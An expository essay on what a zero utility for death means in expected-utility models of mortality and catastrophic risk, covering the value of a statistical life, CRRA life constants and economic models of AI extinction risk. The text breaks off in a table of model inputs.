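# Zero utility at death in expected-utility models of catastrophic risk

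## How expected-utility models weigh a risk of death

Economists use expected-utility models to study choices that offer a possible gain but carry a risk of death. For example, a worker may weigh a job's higher pay against its danger, or a government may weigh the growth a new technology could bring against the chance that it kills everyone. Such a model needs a utility for death as well as for life at each level of income, and by convention economists usually set the utility of death to zero.

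The approach goes back to Yaari's *Uncertain Lifetime, Life Insurance, and the Theory of the Consumer* (1965), which brought the uncertain length of life into the theory of saving. In most earlier models, people died at a fixed, known date, according to the column *My Lunch with Professor Menahem Yaari*. In *The Value of Changes in Life Expectancy* (1988), Rosen worked out what a person in a model like Yaari's would pay to lower the risk of dying at a given age, and later models of catastrophe build on that work.

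A modeller who assigns death a utility of zero must also specify what zero means and how far above it an ordinary life lies. The modeller needs both to calculate the largest risk of death worth taking for a given gain in consumption or length of life. The answer also depends on assumptions that may be false. Most models assume that the value of being alive is separate from what a person consumes, and that the utility of a life is the sum of the utilities of its years. They usually treat death as an outcome on the same scale as any other, and extinction as a large number of deaths.

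### Expected utility

A utility is a number that represents how strongly someone prefers an outcome. An option's expected utility is the average utility of its possible outcomes, weighted by their probabilities. Expected-utility theory recommends the option with the highest expected utility.

Suppose a person now lives at consumption 1, meaning today's average, and can take a gamble that will either double that consumption or kill. Let living at consumption 1 have utility 6, living at consumption 2 have utility 6.5, and death have utility 0. If the chance of death is 5%, the expected utility of the gamble is

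0.95 × 6.5 + 0.05 × 0 = 6.175.

That is more than the 6 from not gambling, so the person gambles. At a 10% chance of death, the gamble's expected utility is only 5.85, so the person declines.

The numbers 6 and 6.5 summarise which gambles the person would accept, and do not measure pleasure. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015) describes the standard way to obtain them, which Frank Ramsey proposed in 1926 and John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern later developed. One assigns arbitrary numbers to the worst and best outcomes, here 0 for death and 6.5 for doubled consumption, then looks for the lottery between them that the person finds exactly as good as keeping present consumption for certain. If that lottery has 12 chances in 13 of doubling consumption and 1 in 13 of death, present consumption lies 12/13 of the way up the scale, at 6.

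The method works only if preferences meet certain conditions. The most important one for death is continuity, which requires that if a person prefers outcome A to B and B to C, they also prefer some lottery between A and C to B. In this example, there must be some chance of death small enough that the person would accept it for doubled consumption. Anyone who drives across town for a better dinner makes roughly this kind of trade, but whether continuity should hold for every kind of death is disputed.

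### Shifting and stretching the scale

Utility scales resemble the Celsius and Fahrenheit scales, as the textbook *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* explains. Ten degrees Celsius is 50 degrees Fahrenheit, and 20 Celsius is 68 Fahrenheit. The second temperature is twice the first in Celsius but not in Fahrenheit, so whether it counts as "twice as warm" depends on the scale. The zero and the size of a degree are conventions, and once they are fixed, every other temperature has a definite value.

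Multiplying every utility by the same positive number, or adding the same number to all of them, doesn't change any choice. If 10 is added to each outcome's utility in the example, the gamble with a 5% chance of death has an expected utility of 0.95 × 16.5 + 0.05 × 10 = 16.175, against 16 for staying put. The person still gambles, because the gamble's expected utility is still higher by 0.175.

Any constant added to the utilities of the living outcomes must also be added to the utility of death. If the modeller adds 10 to the two living outcomes and leaves death at 0, the gamble's expected utility is 0.95 × 16.5 = 15.675, which is less than 16, so the person now refuses. The consumption levels and the odds are the same, but the new utilities represent a different person, who values staying alive far more relative to doubling consumption.

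Rosen puts this in general form. Let a(c) be the utility of living at consumption c, let M be the utility of being dead, and let p be the probability of survival. Expected utility is then

p × a(c) + (1 − p) × M.

Subtracting M from the utility of both states turns this into p × [a(c) − M], which has no term for death. The new utility of living, u(c) = a(c) − M, is the difference between living and dying. Both expressions rank every gamble in the same order, which is why Jones (2023) can call a zero for death "a free normalization" in *The A.I. Dilemma*. The location of the zero is arbitrary, but the person's willingness to take risks determines the size of the gap between living and dying.

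Since each person's utility scale has its own arbitrary zero and unit, the numbers alone do not allow comparisons between people. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes, two people can rank every lottery identically while one finds all the options wonderful and the other finds them all bad. Models of catastrophe mostly avoid this problem by assuming a population of identical people and adding up their utilities. This is an ethical assumption that does not follow from expected-utility theory.

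### From one year to a lifetime

The example treated life as a single period. To model lives of different lengths, economists start from flow utility, u(c), the utility of living one year at consumption c. They usually take lifetime utility to be the discounted sum of these yearly utilities.

Discounting means giving later years less weight. At a discount rate of ρ per year, the utility of a year t years from now counts for e^(−ρt) of its full value. If ρ is 2%, a year 35 years from now counts for about half as much as the present one. At that rate, a person who lived forever at a constant flow utility of 6 would have a lifetime utility of 6/ρ, or 300. In his simplest model, Jones multiplies lifetime utility by the number of people, N, so social welfare is N × u(c)/ρ. Neither N nor ρ affects the decision in that model, because changing either one multiplies the welfare from every option by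 the same factor.

Economists describe the risk of death over time with a hazard rate, the probability per unit of time that death occurs, given that it has not yet occurred. They use the same term for a catastrophe that would strike everyone at once. At a constant hazard rate h, the chance of surviving for t years is e^(−ht). At 1% a year, the chance of surviving 40 years is 67%, so the chance of dying in that time is 33%. This is less than 40 times 1% because only survivors are still exposed to the risk.

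Yaari's contribution was to weight the utility of each future year by the probability of being alive to enjoy it. The rule follows from taking the average over all possible lifetimes, since a year counts in every lifetime long enough to include it. Consider a life of at most two years, with flow utility 6 in each, no discounting, and a 10% chance of dying after the first. One life in ten is worth 6 and the others are worth 12, for an average of 0.1 × 6 + 0.9 × 12 = 11.4. Going year by year gives the same answer, 6 + 0.9 × 6 = 11.4. In continuous time, with S(t) for the probability of surviving to t, expected lifetime utility is

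∫ S(t) × e^(−ρt) × u(c(t)) dt.

This formula implicitly gives each year after death a flow utility of zero, because those years add nothing to the total. Rosen reaches the same expression by assigning every year after death a flow utility of M and then subtracting M from the flow utility of every year, before and after death.

A risk of death also makes people more impatient. When the hazard rate is constant, survival and discounting both shrink the weight of future years exponentially, so the two rates add. In *Mortality, Time Preference and Life-Cycle Models*, Bommier (2007) states the general result that the total discount rate is the mortality rate plus the rate of pure time preference, before going on to challenge Yaari's formula. In the earlier case of a constant flow of 6, adding a 1% hazard rate to a 2% discount rate lowers expected lifetime utility from 300 to 6/0.03, or 200. Removing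 the hazard would therefore be worth 100 units.

### CRRA utility

To go further, a model needs a rule that turns consumption into flow utility. Most use the constant-relative-risk-aversion (CRRA) function,

u(c) = c^(1−γ) / (1 − γ),

with the natural logarithm of c taking its place at γ = 1, where the formula would divide by zero. The parameter γ, the curvature, sets how fast extra consumption loses value. An additional dollar is worth c^(−γ), so at γ = 2 a doubling of consumption cuts the worth of the next dollar to a quarter. "Constant relative" means that rich and poor people have the same attitude to a gamble over a given percentage of their consumption.

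Martin and Pindyck (2019) report in *Welfare Costs of Catastrophes* that researchers in finance and macroeconomics put the curvature between 2 and 5. Martin and Pindyck write η for the curvature and δ for the discount rate, while Jones uses δ for the hazard rate of catastrophe.

At γ = 2 the function reduces to −1/c, which makes it easy to compute by hand:

| Consumption, c | Utility at γ = 2 | Log utility (γ = 1) |
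|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | −4 | −1.39 |
| 1 | −1 | 0 |
| 2 | −0.5 | 0.69 |

All the values at γ = 2 are negative. More consumption still means higher utility, since −0.5 is greater than −1, but the gains shrink quickly. Doubling consumption from today's average raises utility by half a unit, whereas losing three quarters of it lowers utility by 3 units. Utility at this curvature never rises above zero, however rich the person becomes. Log utility has no upper limit, and this difference has large effects when the possible reward for taking a risk is enormous wealth.

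With γ = 2, utility is −100 when consumption is one hundredth of today's average and −1,000 when it is one thousandth, and it falls without limit as consumption approaches zero. Log utility also falls without limit, though much more slowly. A modeller therefore cannot represent death by setting consumption to zero in either function. Any gamble with the slightest chance of death would have an expected utility of minus infinity, so the person in the model would refuse even everyday risks such as crossing a road.

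Negative utilities cause no problem when a model only compares levels of consumption, because the zero point is arbitrary, as it is on the Celsius scale. But if the model also assigns death a utility of zero, every living person appears to be worse off than the dead. The usual remedy is to add a positive life constant, ū, to the utility of living. The gamble at the start of this section used ū = 7, which turns −1 and −0.5 into 6 and 6.5. Jones uses the same constant at this curvature.

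### The value of a statistical life

Economists estimate the gap in utility between living and dying from the small risks that people take or avoid in ordinary life, since nobody can measure it by offering people 1-in-13 chances of death. They express the result as the value of a statistical life (VSL), the rate at which people trade money for small changes in their risk of death.

The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) uses the value of a statistical life (VSL) when it compares the costs and benefits of regulations, and its *Mortality Risk Valuation* gives an example. Suppose that 100,000 people would each pay $100, on average, to lower their risk of dying over the next year by 1 in 100,000. Together they would pay $10 million, and on average one fewer of them would die that year, so the VSL is $10 million. Dividing one person's payment by the reduction in that person's risk, $100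 / 0.00001, gives the same figure.

The EPA has proposed renaming the "value of a statistical life" the "value of mortality risk reduction" because the older name can sound like a price on individual lives. The value is not what anyone would pay to prevent the certain death of a particular person. EPA regulations typically lower people's risks by at most 1 in 1,000 a year, which is far smaller than the risks some models of catastrophe consider.

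Within a model, the VSL is a ratio. For a person who faces only a small risk of death and does not care what happens to their wealth afterwards, the general formula in Martin and Pindyck simplifies to approximately

VSL = (utility of living − utility of being dead) / (utility of one more dollar while alive).

The value of a statistical life (VSL) is the utility gap between being alive and being dead, divided by the utility of an extra dollar to convert it into money. Doubling every utility doubles both quantities, so their ratio stays the same. Adding a constant to the utility of both states doesn't change the gap, so the VSL doesn't depend on where the modeller puts the zero. Given an estimate of the VSL and a utility function that gives the utility of an extra dollar, the modeller can calculate the size of the gap.

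## Choosing what zero utility stands for

Setting the utility of death to zero can be a harmless labelling choice or can determine a paper's result, depending on what the modeller does to the utility of living.

### What the modeller is free to choose

Let L₀ be the utility of living at present consumption, L₁ the utility of living at the higher consumption that a gamble offers, and D the utility of being dead. Taking a probability δ of death raises expected utility if

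(1 − δ) × L₁ + δ × D > L₀,

which rearranges to

δ < (L₁ − L₀) / (L₁ − D).

The right-hand side is the risk cutoff, the largest probability of death worth accepting. Its numerator is the utility gain from higher consumption, and its denominator is the utility gap between the richer life and death. Adding a constant k to L₀, L₁ and D changes neither difference, so the cutoff does not change. Adding k to L₀ and L₁ alone increases the denominator by k but leaves the numerator unchanged. In the earlier gamble on doubled consumption, the cutoff is 0.5/6.5, or 7.7%, and adding 10 to L₀ and L₁ alone lowers it to 0.5/16.5, or 3.0%.

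The life constant ū and the utility of death amount to a single choice. A modeller who keeps the plain CRRA utilities of −1 and −0.5 (at γ = 2) and sets death at −7 gets a cutoff of 0.5/6.5, the same as with ū = 7 and death at zero. Jones can therefore call the choice of zero free and still add that "life must give positive utility in order to be preferred". In an earlier model, Jones had an agent decide whether to do research that would probably raise consumption but had a small chance of killing the agent. He also set death at zero in that model, reasoning that any value would do, and added ū to the utility of living.

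### Death as zero consumption

The most literal way to model death is to let consumption fall to zero and leave the utility function unchanged. Martin and Pindyck note that this works when γ is below 1, because CRRA utility is then zero at zero consumption. At γ = 0.5, for example, utility is 2√c, which is 2 at today's average consumption (c = 1) and 0 at c = 0.

The drawback is that curvature now determines the value of being alive. Economists can express the value of a life-year as a multiple of annual consumption by converting the utility of a year alive into money and dividing by a year's consumption. For plain CRRA utility with γ below 1, this multiple is 1/(1 − γ) at every level of consumption. A life-year is therefore worth two years' consumption at γ = 0.5 and five at γ = 0.8. Someone who chooses γ to match people's attitudes to financial risk also sets the value of a year of life,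 without using any evidence about risks of death. Hall and Jones (2007) say in *The Value of Life and the Rise in Health Spending* that many earlier papers on longevity kept γ between zero and one in their numerical work because their utility functions had no constant.

If γ is above 1, treating death as zero consumption makes it infinitely bad, and the person refuses every risk of death. Martin and Pindyck mention two possible fixes. One is to measure consumption from the lowest level that sustains a tolerable life, but they see no obvious way to find that level, and consumption in their model could fall below it. The other, which they credit to Arrow and Priebsch, is to replace CRRA with a utility function that stays finite at every level of consumption.

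### Death as zero on the plain CRRA scale

A third option is to keep the plain CRRA function, with γ above 1, and set utility rather than consumption to zero at death. Martin and Pindyck test this on a person who lives for two years at consumption 1, with γ = 2 and no discounting. Each year has a utility of −1, so the total is −2. If consumption drops by 75% in the second year, that year's utility is −4 and the total is −5. If she dies just before the second year, that year's utility is zero and the total is −1. Dying therefore raises her total utility by 1, while the drop in consumption lowers it by 3.

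Martin and Pindyck describe the problem as an understatement of the loss from death. They take that loss to be the one unit of utility that the second year would have brought, whereas the 75% cut lowers utility by three units, even though most people would far prefer the cut to death. But the second year's utility was −1, so removing it counts as a gain, which is a worse result than they suggest.

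They then name Hall and Jones as an example of the usual approach of setting utility at death to zero. But Hall and Jones add a constant to the utility of living, and that changes the example:

| How the model treats death (γ = 2) | Two years at c = 1 | Second year cut by 75% | Death after one year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consumption falls to zero, no constant | −2 | −5 | −∞ |
| Utility falls to zero, no constant | −2 | −5 | −1 |
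| Utility falls to zero, ū = 2 | 2 | −1 | 1 |
| Utility falls to zero, ū = 7 | 12 | 9 | 6 |

With ū = 7, death lowers utility by 6 and the cut lowers it by 3, so death is the greater loss, as Martin and Pindyck want. With ū = 2, a year at today's average is better than death, but a year at a quarter of it is still worse. The person prefers the cut to dying only if the constant exceeds 4. The objection therefore rules out setting death at zero on the plain scale, but a model with a large enough constant avoids it. Martin and Pindyck keep the plain function and use the VSL to convert each death into an equivalent loss of consumption.

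### Death as zero after adding a constant

Hall and Jones wanted to explain why health care's share of total US spending rose from 5.2% in 1950 to 15.4% in 2000. In their simplest model, utility after death is zero, and a person with a life expectancy of x years has a lifetime utility of x × u(c), where u(c) is CRRA utility plus the constant ū, which they write as b. People divide their income between ordinary consumption and health care, which lengthens their lives. As people get richer, another dollar of consumption in any year adds less and less utility, but the value of another year of life does not fall.

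The constant produces this result. With γ = 2 and ū = 7, a year of life is worth 6 years of consumption at today's average level. If consumption doubles, a year of life is worth 13 years of consumption at the new level. As long as a given percentage increase in health spending keeps having the same percentage effect on life expectancy, the best ratio of health spending to other consumption is proportional to this value, so it would slightly more than double as consumption doubled. Without the constant, and with γ below 1, a year of life is always worth the same number of years of consumption, so the health share would not rise with income. Hall and Jones's fuller model, in which health care becomes less effective at older ages, typically puts the best share above 30% by the middle of this century.

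A constant can also be negative. Martin and Pindyck report that *The Quantity and Quality of Life and the Evolution of World Inequality* (Becker, Philipson and Soares, 2005) sets utility at death to zero, with a curvature of about 0.8 and a constant below zero. The paper measured inequality between countries by length of life as well as income. The gap had not narrowed up to the 1990s on income alone, but it had when gains in longevity were included.

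At γ = 0.8 the plain function is 5 × c^0.2, which is positive at any consumption above zero, so even the most destitute life is better than death. Adding a negative constant makes death as good as life at some low level of consumption. Suppose the constant is −2 and consumption is again measured in units of today's average. A year at the average then has utility 3, and utility reaches zero at about 1% of the average. The constant also changes how much a poor person's year counts. Without the constant, a year at 5% of average consumption has 55% of the utility of a year at the average, but adding it lowers this to 25%. Any study that adds up years of life across rich and poor countries therefore involves a choice about this weighting, even if the constant is left out.

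The consumption level at which u(c) = 0 is the model's break-even consumption, ω. For γ above 1,

ω = [(γ − 1) × ū]^(1/(1−γ)),

which is 1/7, or 14% of today's average, when γ = 2 and ū = 7. In that model, zero stands for a life at 14% of average consumption as much as it stands for death. Below that level, as Rosen observed of any utility function that starts out negative, the person would rather be dead.

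Rosen found that even people just above break-even can gain from a shared risk of death. He considered people who live off their wealth, have no heirs, and agree that survivors will share what the dead leave. With γ = 2 and ū = 7, someone at 20% of average consumption has a utility of 2, which is better than death. If everyone in the group takes a 30% chance of dying, each survivor's consumption rises to 0.2/0.7, or 29% of the average, where utility is 3.5. Expected utility is then 0.7 × 3.5 = 2.45, so they all gain by taking the risk. Anyone in such a group between 14% and 29% of average consumption would gain from some shared risk of death, though the risk has to be smaller the closer they are to 29%. The same need not hold for people who live on wages, because their earnings stop when they die and leave less for the survivors to share. Still, a modeller who applies the usual constants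 to very poor people should check for this effect.

### When lives differ in length or number

Economists can often ignore the level of utility, because adding the same constant to every outcome doesn't change how the options rank. The level matters when the options contain different numbers of years. Adding a positive constant k to each year of life adds k × T to a life of T years. This amount cancels if T is the same for every option, but otherwise it favours the longer life.

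Suppose a person with γ = 2 and no discounting chooses between 40 years at twice today's average consumption and 80 years at the average. With ū = 7, the short, rich life has a utility of 40 × 6.5 = 260 and the long one has 80 × 6 = 480. With ū = 1.2, the totals are 40 × 0.7 = 28 and 80 × 0.2 = 16, so the short life ranks higher. The ranking switches at ū = 1.5. The person's attitude to consumption is the same in both cases, and they would make identical choices among gambles that involved no risk to life.

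Rosen's normalisation still works in this setting because he subtracts the utility of being dead from every year, both before and after death. Without discounting, this leaves the number of years lived multiplied by the difference in utility between a year alive and a year dead. If that difference is zero at some level of consumption, extra years at that level add no value, however many there are. This is a substantive claim about which lives are worth prolonging, and people could disagree with it.

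A negative gap causes more serious problems. If u(c) = −1, a life of 80 years scores −80 and a life of 40 years scores −40, so health care that lengthens life lowers welfare. Hall and Jones point out that the indifference curves between consumption and life expectancy also bend the wrong way, and that the first-order conditions no longer locate the best choice.

Martin and Pindyck write social welfare as population times plain CRRA utility, with γ above 1. Each living person's utility is therefore negative, so faster population growth lowers welfare. They explain that this result comes only from scaling welfare by population, not from any assumption about crowding or pollution. Under the formula alone, a catastrophe that kills people would also raise welfare, so they treat deaths separately to prevent this.

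A large enough constant makes each person's contribution positive, but this choice of zero also implies that adding a person whose flow utility is zero leaves society neither better nor worse off. Data on how people trade money against their own risk of death cannot establish this, because the data come only from people who already exist.

Health economists argue about a similar zero. They measure the benefits of treatment in quality-adjusted life-years (QALYs), which weight each year by the patient's health, conventionally with 1 for full health and 0 for dead. *Drop Dead*, a review of the theory behind this convention, argues that neither measurement theory nor utility theory requires the anchor at dead, and that QALY gains can be calculated without sorting states of health into better and worse than dead.

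For treatments that improve health without affecting survival, the choice of zero doesn't change the measured gain. Raising a patient from 0.6 to 0.8 for ten years gains 2 QALYs, and adding any constant to both values gives the same answer. But a treatment that gives the patient two more years at 0.6 gains 1.2 QALYs only if the scale's zero marks the point where a year adds nothing, so moving the zero changes the gain. An analyst could anchor the scale to something other than death, but would still need to decide how a year in poor health compares with no year.

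### Checking the zero in a paper

To find out what zero utility means in a paper, a reader can first look for the constant. It may be written explicitly as ū or b, or it may be contained in a "−1" in the utility function, a subsistence level, or a non-zero utility for death. The next step is to work out the sign of flow utility at the lowest consumption anyone in the model reaches, since a function that is positive at today's average may be negative for the poor or after a disaster. The sign of the constant alone does not determine this, as the case of γ = 0.8 shows. If nobody's survival, length of life or existence depends on the choice, the constant cancels and the reader can ignore it. Otherwise, it affects the answer and needs supporting evidence, usually from the VSL.

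Growiec and Prettner (2026), in *The Economics of p(doom)*, make a good test. They ask how large a risk of extinction a benevolent planner would accept in order to build AI that can do every economically valuable task better than people. Their utility function, with the curvature written as γ, is

u(C) = (C^(1−γ) − 1) / (1 − γ),

where C is consumption as a multiple of subsistence. At γ = 2 this is 1 − 1/C. The constant is therefore 1, and it comes from the "−1". Utility is zero at subsistence and positive above it, and Growiec and Prettner restrict C to at least 1. They call non-negative utility essential to their exercise, because utility drops to zero at death. The sign is right, then. But extinction cuts off all later years, so the constant matters, and its real size depends on how far today's consumption lies above subsistence. If today's average were 7 times subsistence, the function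 would represent the same preferences as Jones's with ū = 7, since multiplying it by 7 gives 7 − 1/c, with c measured in today's averages.

Their published results imply a far higher multiple. Let C₀ be today's consumption as a multiple of subsistence. At γ = 2, a discount rate ρ and a growth rate g, total discounted welfare is

1/ρ − 1 / (C₀ × (ρ + g)).

Growiec and Prettner assume growth of 1.75% a year without the AI. With a discount rate of 3% and growth of 30% a year if the AI turns out well, the formula gives a risk cutoff of about 0.54/C₀ when C₀ is large. They report a cutoff of 0.00115% for this case, so C₀ must be about 47,000. That is close to annual consumption per person in the United States in dollars, which suggests that they treat one dollar a year as subsistence. A C₀ this large also makes a year of life worth about 47,000 years of consumption, whereas Jones's figure for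 the United States is 6. With C₀ at 7 and everything else unchanged, the planner would accept a 7.8% chance of extinction.

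## Measuring the gap between living and dying

Economists choose the life constant so that the person in the model trades money for safety at the same rate as real people, as measured by the value of a statistical life (VSL). This keeps the model from accidentally valuing a year of life at 47,000 years of consumption.

### The formula for the VSL

Let w be a person's wealth and p the probability of death (in Rosen's formula, p was the probability of survival). Let u(w) be the utility of being alive with that wealth, and D(w) the utility of being dead and leaving it to others. Expected utility is

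(1 − p) × u(w) + p × D(w).

Martin and Pindyck, who write v for D, get the VSL by asking how much extra wealth would make up for a little extra risk. Raising the risk by a small amount dp lowers expected utility by (u − D) × dp. Adding a small amount of wealth dw raises it by [(1 − p) × u′ + p × D′] × dw, where u′ is the utility of one more dollar to the living person and D′ the utility of one more dollar left behind. The two changes cancel when

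VSL = dw/dp = (u − D) / [(1 − p) × u′ + p × D′].

The denominator is now the utility of an extra dollar, averaged over living and dying. Most studies are of people whose risk is close to zero, and at p = 0 the formula reduces to the simpler ratio given earlier, (u − D)/u′.

A model built on flow utility needs one more step. Suppose a person has T years left at constant consumption c, does not discount, and assigns death a utility of zero. The gap is then T × u(c), and a dollar spent in any one year adds u′(c), so the VSL is T × u(c)/u′(c). Dividing both sides by lifetime consumption, T × c, gives

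VSL / (T × c) = u(c) / (u′(c) × c) = v(c).

The value of a life-year is therefore the VSL as a multiple of what the person will consume over the rest of their life.

### From the VSL to the life constant

Jones uses a VSL of $10 million for a 40-year-old American who might live another 40 years, or $250,000 per year of life. Consumption per person is around $40,000, so v(c) is about 6. Martin and Pindyck get a similar figure from the research literature, where VSL estimates typically range from 3 to 10 times lifetime income or consumption and average about 7.

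With CRRA utility, the value of a life-year is

v(c) = ū × c^(γ−1) − 1/(γ − 1),

or ū + ln c when γ = 1. Setting today's consumption to 1 makes ū equal to v(1) + 1/(γ − 1), or simply v(1) in the log case. A value of 6 then fixes the constant for each curvature:

| Curvature, γ | Life constant, ū | Break-even consumption, ω | ω in dollars a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6 | 0.25% of today's average | about $100 |
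| 2 | 7 | 14% | about $5,700 |
| 3 | 6.5 | 28% | about $11,100 |

All three versions assign the same value to a year at today's average consumption but different values to a year at any other level. At γ = 3, the person would rather be dead than live on $11,000 a year, although much of the world's population lives on less. The VSL of an average American is almost no evidence of how good life is at a quarter of average American consumption, so the modeller is relying on the curvature there.

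Discounting also changes the constant. Jones divides the VSL by 40 undiscounted years, but discounting later years reduces the effective number of years, so the same VSL implies a higher value for each. Kearsley (2026), in *HHS Standard Values for Regulatory Analysis, 2026*, calculates this value for the US Department of Health and Human Services (HHS). A 40-year-old can expect 40.7 more years, which count as 23.1 years at a 3% discount rate and 13.7 at 7%. With a VSL of $14.1 million, a life-year is worth $611,000 at 3% and $1,030,000 at 7%. Without discounting, it would be worth about $346,000.

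US consumption per person was about $56,000 in 2023. The undiscounted figure is 6.2 times that, close to Jones's 6, while the figure at 3% is nearly 11 times. At γ = 2, using the 3% figure raises ū from about 7 to about 12 and lowers the risk cutoff in the earlier gamble on doubled consumption from 7.7% to about 4.4%. A model that discounts future utility at 3% should use the larger constant if its other assumptions are the same. The VSL and consumption should also come from about the same year, because pairing the old $10 million with the newer $56,000 would lower v(c) to 4.5.

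### Official values and the studies behind them

HHS's central VSL for 2026 is $14.1 million, with a range of $6.6 million to $21.5 million, in 2025 dollars. The Department of Transportation's *Departmental Guidance on Valuation of a Statistical Life in Economic Analysis* (2021) puts the current figure at $14.2 million, up from $9.1 million for 2012. The EPA still recommends $7.4 million in 2006 dollars, which analysts must update to the year of their analysis. *The Military VSL* (Kniesner, Sullivan and Viscusi, 2024) reports that the three agencies' values lay between $11.0 million and $11.9 million in 2021 dollars.

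Agencies have recently argued more about when and how to apply such figures. In January 2026 the EPA announced that it would stop assigning a monetary value to certain health effects of ozone and fine particles, citing uncertainty in the estimates. The Regulatory Review's *Valuing and Devaluing Regulatory Benefits* (2026) points out that this in effect gives those benefits no monetary value. The Consumer Product Safety Commission (2026) withdrew its 2024 guidance in February and went back to its previous method, partly because the newer one differed from other federal guidance.

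Most of the evidence comes from wages. Economists compare pay across jobs with different death rates, controlling for education, occupation, region and other characteristics. The VSL is the extra pay divided by the extra risk. Kniesner and colleagues collected 1,025 estimates from 68 labour-market studies. Among studies that used the US census of fatal work injuries, which verifies each death from several records, the researchers' preferred estimates averaged $11.8 million in 2021 dollars. Correcting for journals' reluctance to publish unexpected results lowered the average only to $11.4 million.

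The individual estimates vary far more than the averages suggest. Even the preferred estimates from outside the United States range from $0.94 million at the 5th percentile to $45 million at the 95th. Some of the other estimates are negative, which taken literally would mean that workers accept lower pay to be in more danger. More likely, dangerous jobs differ from safe ones in ways the data do not capture.

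Greenberg, Greenstone and colleagues (2021), in *The Heterogeneous Value of a Statistical Life*, tried to avoid that problem by using US Army records. They studied 430,000 soldiers who finished their first term between 2002 and 2010 and could re-enlist. The Army often changed its re-enlistment bonuses, which varied by occupation, and death rates rose sharply during the wars in Iraq and Afghanistan. An extra $1,000 of bonus raised the chance of re-enlisting by 0.46 percentage points, while an extra 1 in 1,000 risk of dying over four years lowered it by 0.26 points. A soldier would therefore need about $565 to offset that extra risk, which implies a VSL of about $565,000. Across specifications, the average VSL was generally between $500,000 and $900,000, less than a tenth of the usual civilian figure.

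Putting this number into the CRRA formula gives a result that is hard to believe. Suppose a soldier consumes $30,000 a year, roughly the pay in the sample, and has 50 years to live. A VSL of $700,000 is then 0.47 times lifetime consumption. At γ = 2, that makes ū about 1.47 and break-even consumption 68% of the soldier's present level, so the formula implies that the soldier would prefer death to a permanent cut of a third. Greenberg and colleagues argue that soldiers knew the risks, since the Army published its deaths and 61% of the sample had deployed to a combat zone. They also find that people sort themselves by their attitude to danger. At the same risk, men in non-combat jobs had a VSL more than seven times that of men in combat jobs. The low average may therefore describe an unusual group, but it is still a reason not to assume that a VSL of $10 million applies to everyone.

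### Why the VSL works only for small risks

The VSL is a slope measured at a person's present wealth and risk. Multiplying it by a large risk assumes that the slope stays the same throughout, which can be badly wrong under CRRA utility.

Take γ = 2 and ū = 7, so that living at today's consumption has a utility of 6. A person faces an immediate, one-time risk of death p and can remove it by giving up a share x of consumption for good. The most they would give up makes the safe, poorer life exactly as good as the risky one:

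7 − 1/(1 − x) = (1 − p) × 6,

which gives

x = 6p / (1 + 6p).

Multiplying the VSL by the risk gives 6p instead, because the VSL is worth six times lifetime consumption.

| Risk removed, p | Share of consumption given up | VSL × risk |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.6% | 0.6% |
| 1% | 5.7% | 6% |
| 10% | 37.5% | 60% |
| 50% | 75% | 300% |

The shortcut is nearly exact for the risks that safety regulators deal with. At a 10% risk it overstates the payment by more than half, and at 50% it implies that the person would give up three times everything they will ever consume. The true payment grows more slowly as the risk rises because the person loses more utility with each additional dollar they give up. Someone who has already given up three quarters of their consumption gets 16 times as much utility from a dollar as before.

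Martin and Pindyck use the same algebra to compare deaths with economic losses. If the VSL is seven times lifetime consumption and γ = 2, a pandemic that killed 5% of people at random would do as much harm as a 26% fall in everyone's consumption, which is less than the 35% found by multiplying 5% by seven.

They also write that they would expect people to pay much more than the VSL to avoid certain death, but in this example people would pay much less. Setting p to 1 gives a share of 6/7, and paying it would leave people at break-even consumption. With a remaining lifetime consumption of $1.6 million, they would pay about $1.4 million, compared with a VSL of $9.6 million. The compensation people would demand for accepting a risk does grow faster than the risk.

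Applying the value of a statistical life (VSL) to a whole population can measure the size of the loss, but the total can be more than any generation could pay. Martin and Pindyck warn that it can exceed the present value of a country's output over the next 40 years. At $10 million per person and annual output of about $85,000 per person, the total for the United States would equal about 118 years of GDP.

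### The "dead anyway" effect

The VSL also depends on how much danger the person already faces. In the full formula, a higher p gives less weight to the utility of money while alive. If the person does not care what happens to their wealth after death, D′ is zero and the VSL becomes (u − D)/[(1 − p) × u′]. In the running example, this is 6 times lifetime consumption for someone who is otherwise safe, 6.7 times at a 10% risk, and 12 times at a 50% risk. Someone who will probably die has little use for savings, so they will spend more on a small improvement in their chances. Pratt and Zeckhauser called this the "dead anyway" effect. It weakens if the person cares about heirs, and disappears if the person values a dollar left behind as much as a dollar they have while alive.

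The "dead anyway" effect is tiny at ordinary risks. Greenberg and colleagues found that the VSL of men in combat jobs rose from $180,000 at a four-year risk of 1 in 1,000 to $2.02 million at 24 in 1,000. The effect would raise it by only about 2% over that range. Larger bonuses at higher risks would add something, because they make the next dollar worth less, but far too little to explain an elevenfold rise. Either the soldiers' choices depart from the expected-utility model, or the estimates at the two ends reflect something else. A single average VSL would have understated soldiers' losses from the increased danger of the wars by 40%.

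### Spending to reduce the risk from AI

In *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, Jones (2025) uses the value of a statistical life (VSL) to ask how much to spend on preventing a catastrophe. He notes that the United States gave up nearly 4% of GDP to limit a pandemic with a mortality rate of about 0.3%, and that many experts think the risk from AI is at least that large. At $10 million per life, removing a 1% risk of death is worth $100,000 per person, more than a year's GDP per capita.

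In his model a person divides income between consumption c and safety spending x during one period, at the end of which everyone either dies or survives. The risk of extinction, δ(x), falls as spending rises. The person maximises

u(c) + (1 − δ(x)) × β × V,

where V is the utility of the life that remains after the period and β discounts it. Because death has a utility of zero, V is the entire gap between living and dying. The best level of spending satisfies the first-order condition

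u′(c) = −δ′(x) × β × V.

The left side is the utility lost by consuming one dollar less, and the right side is the fall in risk that the dollar buys, multiplied by the value of surviving. Jones rearranges this so that the ratio of safety spending to consumption equals the product of three numbers: the percentage fall in risk from 1% more spending, the risk itself, and the value of remaining life in years of consumption. With cautious values of 0.01, 1% and 180, the ratio is 1.8%.

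The full model uses these inputs:

| Input | Baseline | Range in the simulations |
|---|---|---|
| One-time extinction risk without spending | 1% | 0–2% |
| Share of the risk that spending can remove | 50% | 0–100% |
| Share of the removable risk that one year's GDP would eliminate | 50% | 0–99% |
| Value of remaining life | $10 million | $5–15 million |
| Years until the risk arrives | 10 | 5–20 |
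| Curvature, γ | 2 | fixed |
| Discount factor per year | 0.99 | fixed |

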